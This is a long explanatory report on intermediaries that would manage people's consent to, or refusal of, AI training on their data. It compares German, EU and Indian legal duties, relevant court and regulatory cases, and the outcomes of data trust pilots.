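*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, defends Balkin's model against the claim that it conflicts with the company law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. There is a good case that the two can coexist, because directors have to seek profit within the law, and a statute requiring loyalty to users would limit them much as safety rules do. Investment advisers already owe their clients loyalty, and many of them have shareholders.

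This answers the legal objection better than the commercial one. A company that earns money from users' data would still have reason to interpret its duty as narrowly as possible. Ruth would have to prove disloyalty, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

Khan and Pozen's objection applies less to a data intermediary than to Facebook, because an intermediary doesn't need an advertising business. A non-profit broker funded by members' fees has no shareholders or buyers to please. A broker that has shareholders and earns €2 per yes is much closer to Facebook's position, even if it promises loyalty in its terms of service. In the example of the 10,000 members, a legal duty could raise the expected penalty for a slanted question, but the broker would still gain €6,000 if nobody noticed. Some laws therefore also restrict how an intermediary may profit from the data.

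### Who would pay for a refusal

An intermediary that gains nothing from the use of data avoids these conflicts, but it may struggle to find funding. Even India's Account Aggregators, which serve companies that want data, had trouble at first. Two of the country's largest conglomerates, Reliance Industries and Aditya Birla Group, gave up their new licences in 2019–20. *How Price Wars Hurt Account Aggregators* (Singh, 2023) suggests that they may not have found a solid business case, and calls the aggregators' business model "broken". In Inc42's *Expectations Vs Reality*, the chief executive of the lender KreditBee said none of the licensed companies had worked out a clear model.

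The network has grown enormously since then, though the number of linked accounts doesn't show whether the aggregators make a profit. Lenders have been willing to pay because they need the records, but a broker whose members mostly refuse AI training would have little to offer developers.

Low prices can also be a warning. In Gujarat, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit would have cost more at most of them, which suggests that some auditors never took the readings. An intermediary that charges too little may similarly save money on work that clients rarely check, such as passing on withdrawals.

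The members could pay, but only if enough of them were willing. If the broker with 10,000 members costs €100,000 a year to run, an annual fee of €10 each would cover it. If only one member in 20 will pay, each of those 500 would have to pay €200, and many would probably leave.

California's charge on data brokers avoids this difficulty because brokers have to pay it whether or not people refuse. A similar charge on AI developers could fund a registry of refusals, but imposing one would require a law. Until then, the registry has to depend on grants, donations or its members' fees, and anyone thinking of using it should ask how many months it could keep running on the money it has now.

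## Read the legal duties and their limits

Three laws already restrict how an intermediary may earn money and whose interests it must serve. Germany recognises services that manage cookie consent, the EU regulates companies that arrange data sharing, and India has begun taking applications to become Consent Managers. All three laws address conflicts of interest when an intermediary has a stake in people's answers, but none clearly requires a company to deal with the intermediary.

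| | Germany: recognised consent services | EU: data intermediation services | India: Consent Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may register | Any service that meets the conditions; recognition is optional | Providers must notify a national authority before they start | Indian companies with a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees) |
| Permitted income | Nothing that gives the service a stake in people agreeing | Fees, but no use of the data for the provider's own ends | No set model, but income must fit the duty to the individual |
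| Conflict rules | Independence from companies that gain from consent | A separate legal entity | A fiduciary duty, and limits on managers' ties to data users |
| Access to the data | Only to manage consent | Only to pass the data on, with some extra services on request | The contents must be unreadable to the Consent Manager |
| Supervision | Federal data protection commissioner | National authorities | Data Protection Board |
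| Must companies accept it? | No | No | No express duty |
| What it covers | Storing and reading information on devices | Data sharing in general | Consent to the use of digital personal data |

### A German service that websites can ignore

Germany has the strictest rule on financial interests. Under section 26 of the TDDDG, its law on privacy in telecommunications and digital services, a recognised service must have "no economic self-interest in the granting of consent" (DATUREX's translation, *§ 26 TDDDG*). A consent broker that earned €2 each time someone consented would therefore not qualify. The service must also be independent of companies that may have such an interest, use people's choices only to manage consent, and submit a security plan.

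On 4 November 2025 the federal data protection commissioner approved the first such service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information recognised first service*. The service, Consenter, is a free browser extension from a company that grew out of university research in Berlin. ECDF's *Fewer cookie banners* (2026), an announcement from one of the research centres involved, explains that users decide once what they will allow for each purpose. The extension then sends those choices to every website they visit that supports the relevant standards.

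A recognized service can still earn money from websites. Consenter earns revenue only from website operators that buy its cookie banner. The commissioner evidently considered this compatible with section 26, and selling a banner is different from selling consent. But some commercial pressure may remain. heise's *Against the flood of cookie banners* reports that Consenter's team wants to prove that real transparency can raise consent rates, which would also help sell the banner.

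Consenter's bigger problem is that websites can ignore it. Section 26 required the government to make rules ensuring that websites take recognised services into account. The company 1&1 Mail & Media, which runs the web portals GMX and WEB.DE, lobbied for websites to have a choice, according to its register entry *Festlegung eines auf Freiwilligkeit basierenden Ansatzes in der geplanten Durchführungsverordnung* (2024). In *Mehrwert für Verbraucher:innen beim Einsatz von Einwilligungsdiensten schaffen* (2024), the consumer federation vzbv made the modest request that websites that chose to use a consent service should have to accept the decisions people made through it. The government opted for voluntary participation, and the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 515/24* (2024) confirms that the ordinance does not make implementation mandatory for businesses.

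Hardly any websites voluntarily took Consenter's signals into account, according to its developer's reply to a user, reproduced in BrowserTotal's *Recensioner für Consenter Einwilligungsagent*. The user had refused everything and still saw banners on every page. Existing CMPs rarely implement the signals either, so the company built its own banner for websites and added a function that hides other companies' banners.

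Hiding a consent banner works as a refusal only if the site waits for an answer before it starts tracking, and many sites don't. Hiding the banner also can't communicate partial consent, such as agreeing to visitor statistics but not to advertising.

The extension's Firefox version had 597 users in mid-May 2026. The Chrome version, released five months earlier, probably has more. But even a popular extension would need websites to honor its users' choices. California's DROP, which data brokers have to obey, has attracted more than 550,000 people. People have more reason to register a choice when somebody must act on it, though the comparison is rough because the two services do different jobs.

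The European Commission proposed a stronger rule in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. Websites would have had to respect a choice a user made in one central place, such as the browser. The member states rejected the rule in October 2026, after Germany and France opposed it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament could still try to restore it.

Section 26 would do little for Ruth's photos even if every website took part. It covers consent to storing information on a user's device or reading information from it, as cookies do. A developer that trains a model on a photo already stored on its own servers does neither. An intermediary that advertises German recognition has therefore passed a demanding test of independence, but only for managing consent to cookies and similar access to devices.

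### The EU's neutral go-betweens

The EU's Data Governance Act is broader, covering services that set up commercial relationships for sharing data between people or companies that have it and those that want to use it. If Ruth licensed her health records to a developer through a broker, the Act could cover that broker. It might not cover a registry that only collected refusals, because the registry wouldn't arrange any sharing.

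A provider must notify a national authority before it starts. It may use the data only to make it available to data users, and its prices can't depend on whether a client also buys its other services. When it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interest. It must also run the service through a separate legal entity, so a cloud company that trained AI models couldn't use the same subsidiary to build the models and run a data broker service for Ruth.

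Separation makes it harder to move data within a group unnoticed, but both subsidiaries still have the same owner. The Act also lacks Germany's ban on providers gaining from consent. A provider could be neutral between developers and still charge each of them per record, which would give it a reason to want more people to consent.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) counts 27 registered providers, far fewer than the 100 to 150 the Commission had expected. Governments are partly to blame. In May 2024 the Commission began proceedings against 18 member states that had not notified it of a supervising authority, and six still had not done so by November 2025. Awareness of these services is also low.

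Providers also blame the rules. In one survey of the Act's expert board, half of the respondents found the separate-entity requirement especially burdensome, and one mid-sized company put the extra overhead at more than €1 million. Others complained that they could not enrich data or analyse it across sectors, which limited what they could sell. According to the French authority, the count is also low because some companies seem to avoid the rules by claiming to serve a "closed group".

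The Digital Omnibus would make registration voluntary and drop the separate entity. The Commission estimates that the second change would cut a typical provider's fixed costs by 17%. It assumes that the number of providers rises by 0.8% to 1.4% for each 1% fall in costs, which gives

17% × 0.8 ≈ 14% and 17% × 1.4 ≈ 24%.

For the 27 providers that exist, these percentages mean four to six new ones. They would mean 21 to 36 if there were 150 providers, the number the Commission once hoped for.

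The Commission also concedes that its plan could reduce oversight, make the market less transparent and weaken users' trust, though it expects these effects to be limited while the market is small. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, wants registration to stay compulsory. In *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus*, EDRi argues that a trust label becomes "hollow" if the duties behind it are weakened, and that the Commission never established why so few companies had registered.

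EDRi has the better argument on registration. All the savings the Commission calculates for intermediaries come from dropping the requirement for a separate entity. It mentions registration fees but gives no figure for them. Lawmakers could relax the expensive separate-entity rule and keep registration, which is cheap and at least lets Ruth see who runs a service and which authority to complain to. However, compulsory registration has not produced many intermediaries for her to choose from, and keeping it won't change that.

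Parliament has not yet decided whether to keep registration compulsory. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), dated 5 June, advises the two lead committees, which cover industry and civil liberties. Later that month the lead committees published a joint draft report with new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). They presented it on 13 July and left negotiations over amendments until after the summer (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026).

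The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate. The existing Act therefore still applies in December 2026, and a client can look up a provider in the EU's public register. If a provider that should be in the register is missing, the client has reason to ask for at least an explanation.

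### India's fiduciaries and their empty board

India comes closest to giving Ruth a representative of her own. The First Schedule of its 2025 data protection rules requires a Consent Manager to act in a fiduciary capacity towards the individual. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, contrasts this with European consent management platforms, which work for the website that installs them.

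The Schedule turns the duty into specific restrictions. A Consent Manager must avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that use data, and must have measures to prevent conflicts arising from its directors' and senior managers' shareholdings, jobs or business relationships. It has to publish who owns more than 2% of its shares. It can't subcontract its duties, and nobody can buy control of it without the Data Protection Board's approval. These rules would make it harder for an AI developer to take over a Consent Manager quietly or put its own people on the board.

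The Schedule doesn't prescribe how a Consent Manager earns its money. India's Account Aggregators charge for each successful transfer of financial records, and the Schedule doesn't expressly forbid a similar fee. A Consent Manager paid this way would have to show that its income didn't influence how it treated people who wanted to refuse.

A Consent Manager must also handle data without being able to read it. If Ruth lived in India and wanted her hospital to send her records to a research company, the hospital and the company would first have to join her Consent Manager's platform. She would approve the request there, and the hospital would send the records in a form that only the research company could open. The Consent Manager would log her consent and the transfer, keep the log for at least seven years, and give her a machine-readable copy if she asked.

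This prevents the Consent Manager from selling her records or training a model on them, but it also prevents it from checking what the hospital sent. If she agreed to share her scans and the hospital included her psychiatric notes, the log would show one successful transfer, and somebody at the receiving end would have to find the mistake.

A Consent Manager's finances also limit the protection the law offers. The required net worth of ₹2 crore excludes the smallest applicants, but the Act allows penalties of up to ₹50 crore for breaking its general provisions. A company with the minimum net worth could pay only 4% of the maximum penalty. A client should ask about insurance as well as net worth, since a fine that bankrupts the Consent Manager won't compensate the people the company harmed.

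So far, there is little supervision in practice. The Board can demand information from a Consent Manager, order it to correct a failure, and suspend or cancel its registration after a hearing, under the rule reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Rule 4*. The rule took effect on 13 November 2026, and IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that the government announced the next day that companies could apply to register. The Board, which is supposed to assess the applications, had no chairperson or members.

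The ministry invited candidates for the five posts in May. On 14 November it had still not finalised the appointments, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Twelve days later, Verma (2026) asked in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board was ready for the Consent Managers. The portal can collect forms in the meantime, but under the rule, the Board decides whether to register a company.

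The delay needn't harm anyone yet, because the provisions that let people act through a Consent Manager, and most penalties, take effect only on 13 May 2027. But if the Board's members arrive late, they will have to rush the vetting of the first applicants or leave the public without registered services. The Board must publish the details of each company it registers, so a client can check whether a service that calls itself a Consent Manager is registered.

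The law also does not expressly require companies to join a platform. The Schedule refers to companies "onboarded" onto a platform, and the Act lets individuals use a Consent Manager but does not clearly state that every company must cooperate. If the hospital joined and the developer did not, Ruth would have to deal with the developer directly. As with German websites, companies may stay out when participation is optional, but an Indian company that needs consent has more reason to join because a Consent Manager can bring it valid permissions.

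### Who answers when a platform fails

An intermediary's duties matter less if it can blame someone else for a failure. Courts and regulators have begun to divide responsibility for cookie consent, where a person's choice may pass through a standard, a consent management platform (CMP), a website and dozens of advertisers.

The leading European case concerns IAB Europe, which writes the standard behind most European consent strings. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined it €250,000. IAB Europe argued that it only published a standard and did not handle anybody's data. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the core of that defence in March 2024. It held that a consent string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that an organisation that sets binding rules for how others create and share the strings can be a joint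 controller, which means it shares legal responsibility for creating and sharing them, even if it never sees one.

The court also held that IAB Europe was not automatically responsible for what websites and advertisers later did with the preferences. The Belgian Market Court applied this ruling in May 2025. It annulled the authority's original decision on procedural grounds, but still found IAB Europe jointly responsible for handling preferences within its framework and upheld the fine. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for the advertising auctions that followed.

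A registry for AI preferences could be treated similarly if it set the format and rules that developers had to follow. If a flaw in those rules turned Ruth's refusal into consent, the registry could hardly claim that it had only passed on her preference. Joint controllers can each be liable for all the damage they cause together, so Ruth would not have to work out their shares before claiming compensation. But if a developer received a correct refusal and trained on her photos anyway, the reasoning in the IAB Europe case suggests she would have to pursue the developer.

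California has held a business responsible for a failure in its vendor's privacy software. The clothing retailer Todd Snyder used outside privacy software, and for 40 days in 2024 its website's opt-out did not work because the cookie banner vanished before visitors could use it. In May 2025 the state's privacy regulator, now called CalPrivacy, ordered the company to pay $345,178. The sum also covered other violations, such as demanding more information than the company needed from people making privacy requests. The regulator found that the retailer would have noticed the fault if it had monitored its website, and its head of enforcement said that using a consent management platform doesn't get a business "off the hook".

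Both outcomes make sense because the body that designs a system can correct a flaw for everyone who uses it, while the business that installs it can check whether it works on its own site. For an AI developer, the Californian decision is a warning against relying on a registry's assurances. If a law required the developer to respect refusals, a faulty connection to the registry would probably be a poor excuse, at least if a simple test would have revealed the fault.

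Neither case made the software vendor pay. A client that hires an intermediary should therefore settle in the contract who pays for a failure, and should run its own regular tests of the connection. Ruth, who uses a free registry, can't negotiate a contract and depends on a regulator to find the fault.

### When a developer doesn't need consent

Even an honest, well-supervised consent broker cannot stop a developer from using data it can lawfully use without consent. This is the main limit of all three regimes, and it affects much of the data developers train on.

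In the EU, a developer can use personal data without asking for consent if it has a legitimate interest. It has to name a lawful purpose, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Ruth can still object, but a broker that records only consents will have no way to send her objection.

In April 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied for an emergency injunction, which the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused on 23 May.

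The judges accepted that developing AI was a legitimate purpose and saw no less intrusive way to achieve it as effectively. They recognised that Meta would process a great deal of data, including data about third parties and children who appeared in adults' posts. They weighed this against the safeguards. Meta would use only posts that were already public and would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

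The ruling is weaker than a general permission to train on personal data. The court made only a preliminary assessment in urgent proceedings, and the case concerned a company that could notify its own users. A developer that scraped Ruth's gardening forum would have no account through which to notify her. If giving people the chance to object helps make training lawful, that developer would find its training harder to defend. Consulting a registry of objections could strengthen its case, which gives such a registry some leverage that a consent broker lacks.

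According to KIberblick, many developers already rely on legitimate interest, although the legal position is disputed. The EU may soon settle the question in their favour. The member states' text would add an Article 88 *bis* to the GDPR, expressly allowing the use of personal data on this basis to develop and operate AI. The privacy group noyb condemned the change as "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). As of December 2026 the change isn't yet law, so developers must still justify their training under the general test.

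Rudl reports that the member states' version would keep the right to object. The Commission's original proposal called for an "unconditional" right, which could matter more to intermediaries than any rule on registration. Under that proposal, Ruth would no longer have to point to her particular situation, so a registry could deliver 10,000 identical objections as easily as one.

India's Act leaves a larger gap because it doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. The Act gives the example of a person who shares her views on social media while blogging. If Ruth lived in India, a developer could take personal details from her public forum posts without her consent. Her Consent Manager would have no consent to withhold, and she would have no right under the Act to object. But the exemption should not apply to the photo of Ruth if her sister posted it on her own initiative,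 because Ruth did not make it public.

What an intermediary can do for Ruth therefore depends on the item as much as on the intermediary.

| Ruth's data | In the EU | In India, from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts she made public | A developer may claim a legitimate interest; an intermediary can help her object | Outside the Act |
| A photo of her that her sister made public | The same, and Ruth can object although she didn't post it | Normally needs Ruth's consent, which a Consent Manager can manage |
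| Health records at her hospital | Need her explicit consent or another exception, such as one for research | Normally need her consent, with an exemption for some research |

A consent broker is most useful for the health records, because the hospital controls them and the law protects them most. Even there, a research exception could let a project go ahead without asking Ruth. For the public posts, she needs an intermediary that can send objections and, where she owns the copyright, rights reservations. Before signing up with an intermediary, she should ask which of these instructions it can send and which developers have to act on them.

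## Judge a data trust by what pilots delivered

Consent brokers and registries pass on what Ruth tells them, while the trustees of a data trust would decide and bargain for her and owe her their loyalty. Courts have enforced that kind of loyalty over land and money for centuries. The idea that people could pool their own data rights in a trust dates only from about 2016, and most attempts to build one have stopped at a design or a prototype.

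### How a trust works

A trust separates control of something from the benefit of it. Trusts developed in medieval England, where a crusader might put his land in another man's name before he left. If that man refused to give it back, the ordinary courts offered no remedy, so the court of equity intervened. Delacroix and Lawrence's *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) proposed using trusts for personal data.

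Suppose Ruth wanted to put her health records under a trust. She would be the settlor, the person who puts something into the trust and agrees to its terms, which might allow diagnostic research and forbid advertising. The trustees would manage what she put in and have to follow those terms. Ruth would also be a beneficiary, one of the people the trustees act to benefit. Settlors and beneficiaries would usually be the same people, but Ruth could also entrust her genetic data for the benefit of her relatives, who share much of it.

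The trust holds Ruth's rights over the records, such as the right to get a copy or to have them erased. The records themselves could stay at the hospital, or the trustees could have a specialist organisation store them.

Trustees owe a duty of loyalty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. They can take a salary but can't otherwise profit from the trust. A trustee who owned shares in a developer that wanted the records would have a conflict of interest even if the deal was good for the members. Delacroix and Lawrence reject Balkin's proposal for information fiduciaries because of the same kind of conflict.

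A court can supervise the trustees and intervene if they break the terms. If Ruth complains, the trustees have to show that they acted loyally, prudently and impartially, whereas in most disputes she would have to prove that they hadn't. This would help her a great deal, because an intermediary usually holds nearly all the evidence about its own conduct. But these duties don't bind developers. If a developer ignores the trustees' refusal, the trustees can only use the rights Ruth already had. Ruth would also recover little from careless trustees who have no money, so Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether trustees should carry liability insurance and who would pay for it.

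They propose many trusts rather than a single national one, some with public and some with private funding, each with its own terms. One might give medical researchers free access, another might seek the highest price, and a third might share as little as possible. Ruth would join the one closest to her views and could switch later. For this to work, trustees must be able to exercise her rights, developers must have a reason to bargain with the trustees, and enough people must join.

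### Whether trustees can hold Ruth's rights

A legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that works on access to data, concluded that data isn't property in the sense that trust law requires. The ODI called UK trust law "inappropriate" for data trusts, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that helped write the report.

Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights, and that these needn't be rights of ownership. When a solicitor keeps clients' money in a bank account, the solicitor holds in trust a right to be paid by the bank, rather than particular notes or coins. In a case involving the boxing promoter Don King, an English court even accepted a trust over contracts that the holder could not transfer. On this view, what matters is which rights the law gives Ruth over her data.

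This answers the objection about property, but the boxing case helps Ruth less than it seems to. The promoter in that case kept contracts he already held, for the benefit of a partnership, whereas Ruth wants somebody else to exercise her rights. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that the GDPR doesn't let her delegate the rights of access, erasure and portability (moving data to another service). Article 80 lets her authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for her, but it doesn't mention those three rights. Legislators would have to add them, which Delacroix and Lawrence think EU law would permit. They add that an intermediary based on a contract would face the same obstacle.

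Ruth could hand over some other rights more easily. Trustees commonly hold intellectual property, so a trust could own the copyright in the photos she took and reserve it against text and data mining. That trust would have a firmer legal basis today than one that depends on exercising her GDPR rights. *Balancing Privacy and Data Utilization* (Lassak, Püschel and colleagues, 2025) also notes that California's privacy law lets "authorized agents" request deletion or opt out of data sales for a consumer.

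### Whether developers would have to bargain

Delacroix and Lawrence expect trustees to gain bargaining power by pooling many people's rights. How much they gain depends on whether the developer can manage without the members.

Suppose a developer needs records from 50,000 patients, and Ruth's hospital has 60,000. If 5,000 patients join a trust that refuses, the developer can use the other 55,000 and ignore the trust. If 15,000 join, only 45,000 remain and the developer has to negotiate. For a rare disease with 300 known patients, a trust representing 200 of them might be able to block a project.

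Competition between trusts would weaken this power. If the 15,000 patients belonged to three trusts of 5,000 each, the developer would need only one to agree, and each trust would know that another might settle first. Delacroix and Lawrence want a variety of trusts because people's views differ, but they also expect trusts to gain influence as they grow, and it is hard to have both variety and size. They suggest that trusts with compatible terms could share data. To keep their bargaining power, the three trusts would also have to coordinate their refusals.

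Trustees also need the power to withdraw data from a company whose plans they dislike, but the law gives them only part of it. A company that relies on a legitimate interest can sometimes override an erasure request, and a researcher can refuse one that would seriously impair the study. Delacroix and Lawrence admit that credit reference agencies could usually resist erasure, which leaves a trust with little more than the right to demand information. Erasure would also come too late for a model that has already been trained.

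Trustees could still make repeated requests for members' data, which few individuals have time to do. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study of requests for personal data in which a substantial share of organisations broke the law in their replies. A second request sometimes produced data that an organisation had withheld the first time, and some large organisations said nobody had ever sent them a request. Trustees who sent requests for thousands of members could compare the replies and spot implausible ones. This might be the most useful thing a trust could do for Ruth, who doesn't know which developers have her photos.

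### Whether people would join

Lassak and colleagues ran the largest test of whether people would accept a data trustee, a broader term than "data trust" that covers most independent bodies that manage access to data. They surveyed 714 people in Germany in 2023 and 1,036 in the United States in January 2024, with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender and education. Only 14% of the Germans and 27% of the Americans had heard of data trustees.

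Each participant read two scenarios. In one, a doctor proposed sharing the participant's medical details with Dawi, a service that would let others use the data under certain conditions. The invented name avoided the word "trustee". Other scenarios concerned data from cars, smart devices and internet use. The researchers randomly varied eight features, including who ran Dawi, who supervised it, who received the data and whether it was anonymous.

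On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their likelihood of using the service at an average of 3.1 in Germany and 3.8 in the United States, and about 30% rejected the idea outright. Germans were most resistant when the data came from smart devices, with 41% giving the lowest possible rating. In both countries, people thought the service would be more useful to society than to themselves.

Anonymity, the expected benefits and the identity of the recipient influenced people most. Who ran the service and who supervised it mattered less. This is awkward for supporters of data trusts, whose main argument concerns the trustee's duties. However, the scenarios included certificates and auditors but no duty of loyalty that a court could enforce. The eight features explained at most 16% of the variation in Germans' answers and 9% in Americans', so most of it came from something other than Dawi's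 design.

The low ratings may also understate the demand for trustees who protect people, because every scenario was an offer to share data. Ruth, who would like somebody to refuse developers on her behalf, might have rated Dawi a 1 because she didn't want to share anything with it. The study measured how much people wanted a data-sharing service in an imagined situation, which is much less informative about whether they would join a trust that mostly refused to share their data.

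Many people will refuse to share their data when something alarms them. In 2021 NHS Digital, which then handled England's health data, announced a new way of collecting patients' records from general practitioners (GPs). More than a million people opted out in one month, according to the University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects*. But opting out of one scheme takes much less thought than comparing the terms of several trusts.

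Delacroix and Lawrence worry that mainly people who already understand the risks would join, leaving out the most vulnerable. They suggest that large companies might have to tell users about data trusts, or that the state might assign everyone who makes no choice to a publicly funded trust, as some pension systems do. They urge caution about the second idea, and want regular reminders and an easy way out. A default trust would have the same weakness as Shoptet's default opt-out, because most members would never have chosen its terms. But its trustees would owe those members loyalty, which would be an advantage over a shop platform.

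### Three ODI pilots that ended in designs

The Open Data Institute (ODI) ran the first well-known data trust pilots between December 2018 and the end of March 2019, with money from the UK government. The ODI planned to finish with a design for each trust and a recommendation to the organisations involved, so the pilots could not have shown how a working trust treats its members.

The Royal Borough of Greenwich and the Greater London Authority took part in one pilot, which looked at data on parking for coaches and electric cars, and at sensors that would monitor and control the heating in a block of council housing. The heating data would have described what happened in people's homes. Involve, a charity that promotes public participation in decisions, asked some Londoners about their hopes and fears. Involve's *Report on Greater London Authority/Royal Borough of Greenwich data trust pilot*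 describes a generic decision-making procedure based on interviews, workshops and one small session with the public. The pilot produced this procedure but did not record and enforce any tenant's choices.

The second pilot came closer to AI training. WILDLABS Tech Hub, a conservation technology programme, wanted to pool pictures of animals and animal products to train software that would help border officers recognise illegal goods. According to the OECD, the pilot drew on a study with eighteen senior figures from law enforcement, technology, science and conservation. The pictures would have come from researchers and conservation groups, so the preferences involved were mainly those of organisations. The Open Data Institute thought trustees could be useful because the academics who collect the pictures and the developers who want them have conflicting interests. When the results came out,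 WILDLABS was still looking for money to set up the trust.

In the third pilot, the ODI and WRAP, a non-profit that campaigns against waste, explored whether a trust could help food manufacturers and retailers measure the food they throw away. Other schemes for sharing such data already existed. *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* (Bunting and Lansdell, 2019) reports that it was unclear whether the benefits would outweigh the costs and risks.

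Bunting and Lansdell reviewed all three pilots and found that none had settled what its trust was for, and that each had risked developing technology before doing so. UKAuthority reported that the ODI also found it hard to estimate the work needed to build and run a trust. The "huge demand" the ODI described came from organisations that wanted to explore data trusts, and few of them can have known how much work one would involve.

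The interviews revealed a more basic disagreement about what trustees are for. Many of the organisations that would supply data wanted precise control over how it was used. Bunting and Lansdell thought a trust also needed discretion, because nobody can predict every use, and a trust that sought agreement on each one might never decide anything. Discretion can also protect smaller members from larger ones.

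Loyal trustees can fail to represent Ruth faithfully unless the trust's terms give her a veto over uses of her own data. They owe loyalty to all the members and have to follow those terms. If the terms allow "research that benefits patients", the trustees may do nothing wrong by approving a company's diagnostic model that Ruth would have refused, and a court would probably not intervene merely because she disagreed.

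### Patient records, a fishing town and a birth cohort

The Data Trusts Initiative wanted to go further than the ODI and help communities create real trusts. It defined a data trust much as Delacroix and Lawrence do (Data Trusts Initiative, 2021).

One of its projects grew out of the revolt over GP records. The team at Manchester surveyed GPs and people who had opted out, interviewed patients and campaigners, and held two focus groups with the Patients Association. Most people who opted out did so because they didn't trust the organisations involved, according to Rural Services Network's *Research shows patients want more control*. The Patient Information Forum reports that participants generally liked the idea of a legal trust and wanted patients among the trustees. They also wanted continuing control over their records, and some wanted to decide case by case.

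Manchester then built a prototype portal for choosing how researchers could use one's health data, and tested it in two more focus groups. Participants broadly supported it, but the team concluded that many people would need to learn more about health data before they could use such controls. The team doesn't describe a live service in which patients' choices determined whether researchers received their records. The portal let people set their own preferences but didn't show how trustees would use their judgement, so it is closer to a consent broker than to the trust in the project's name.

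In March 2022 the Initiative announced two further pilots (Gardner, 2022). One was in Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon, where two architects planned to help residents decide together how to use local data on matters such as health and the environment. Prospect Brixham promised a year of workshops, local stories and a data competition, leading to a community data trust (*Our Data Our Place*, 2022).

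The organisation behind the Brixham pilot still exists, and the University of Plymouth's *Stories of Us* lists it among the partners in a 2026 community project. But neither page names trustees or describes a decision by a trust about anybody's data, so the pilot's outcome is unclear. Even if residents had formed a trust, a collective decision about local data might not have shown a developer what any one resident wanted.

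The other pilot concerned Born in Scotland, a study that would follow children from before birth and combine medical, administrative and social data about them. Unlike Ruth, a baby can't be a settlor, so parents would set the terms, and the trustees would have to represent children whose views nobody could yet know. The project aimed to give young people a voice in these decisions. The University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* lists a July 2023 paper on the opportunities and challenges of using a trust for health research, which is useful preparation but not a test of whether a trust works.

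### A smart district and fifteen choirs

The best-known proposal never reached a pilot. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a district full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. In 2019 it proposed an Urban Data Trust, an independent body that would approve or reject plans to collect data there. It would not have been a trust in the legal sense. It would have made one decision for everybody who walked past a sensor, without recording what any of them wanted. Sidewalk Labs dropped the idea in October 2019 under an agreement with Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the project, and abandoned the district in May 2020.

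Element AI, a Canadian AI company, stressed that it was important to use pilot projects to test new ways of governing data. A development project in Toronto collapsed before reaching that stage. The company that hoped to build the district had also designed the body that would judge its plans, so residents had an obvious reason to be suspicious. But the collapse doesn't show how a body with independent founders would have behaved.

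The closest test on AI training data came from Serpentine, a public art institution in London, which worked with 15 choirs from across the UK on ways to govern recordings used for training. The choirs had recorded songs for *The Call*, an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst that used AI models trained on the singers' voices. Serpentine's *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) presents the project as a prototype for museums, galleries and similar institutions. Serpentine itself put "Trust" in quotation marks, which is sensible because many projects use the word loosely.

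This project had two advantages over the others. It concerned actual training data, and the people who supplied the data knew about the training in advance. A choir that objected at the start could have declined to sing, but Ruth can't withhold photos that a developer may have copied years ago.

The arrangement also dealt with choirs, and a choir may agree even though one of its singers objects. One voice is hard to remove from a choral recording, so if one member of a 40-person choir later withdrew, somebody would have to decide whether to discard the whole recording or keep using it against her wishes. Delacroix and Lawrence recognise a similar difficulty with data from shared devices, and let each trust write its own rules for people who leave. Serpentine's summary reports no case in which an outside developer asked for the recordings and was refused. The experiment is therefore better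 evidence that groups can take part in decisions about training data than that a developer will obey those decisions.

### Failed, unfunded or untested

A data trust's design fails if people use it and it produces bad results. But a project can also stop because nobody pays for it or wants to join, or because it was only meant to produce a report, so we can't conclude from these projects that data trusts don't work.

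| Project | What it produced | Did it hold and act on individuals' preferences? | How to read the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwich | A procedure for making decisions | No | Not tested |
| Wildlife pictures | A study and a design | No; the data came mainly from organisations | Not tested; needed money to continue |
| Food waste | A study of whether a trust would help | No; the data came from companies | Not tested; benefits uncertain |
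| GP records | A prototype portal | Only in focus groups | Not tested in live use |
| Brixham | Community activities | None reported | Unclear |
| Born in Scotland | Research on the model | None reported | Not tested, on the published evidence |
| Toronto | A proposal | No | Dropped before a test |
| Choirs | A prototype for recordings | Groups took part; no effect on an outside developer reported | Partly tested |

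No project in the table clearly belongs in the first category. The food waste pilot comes nearest, because even its supporters couldn't show that a trust was worth the cost. The wildlife pilot's partners wanted to use its design, but a lack of money stopped them. Most of the others never reached the point where a trustee could have let anyone down.

A run of projects that don't get past the design stage is still evidence of a practical problem. If data trusts were cheap to build and people were eager to join, at least one of these pilots should have a public record of decisions by now. Anyone who needs an intermediary this year should count the lack of such a record heavily against a new trust, even if the legal theory is sound.

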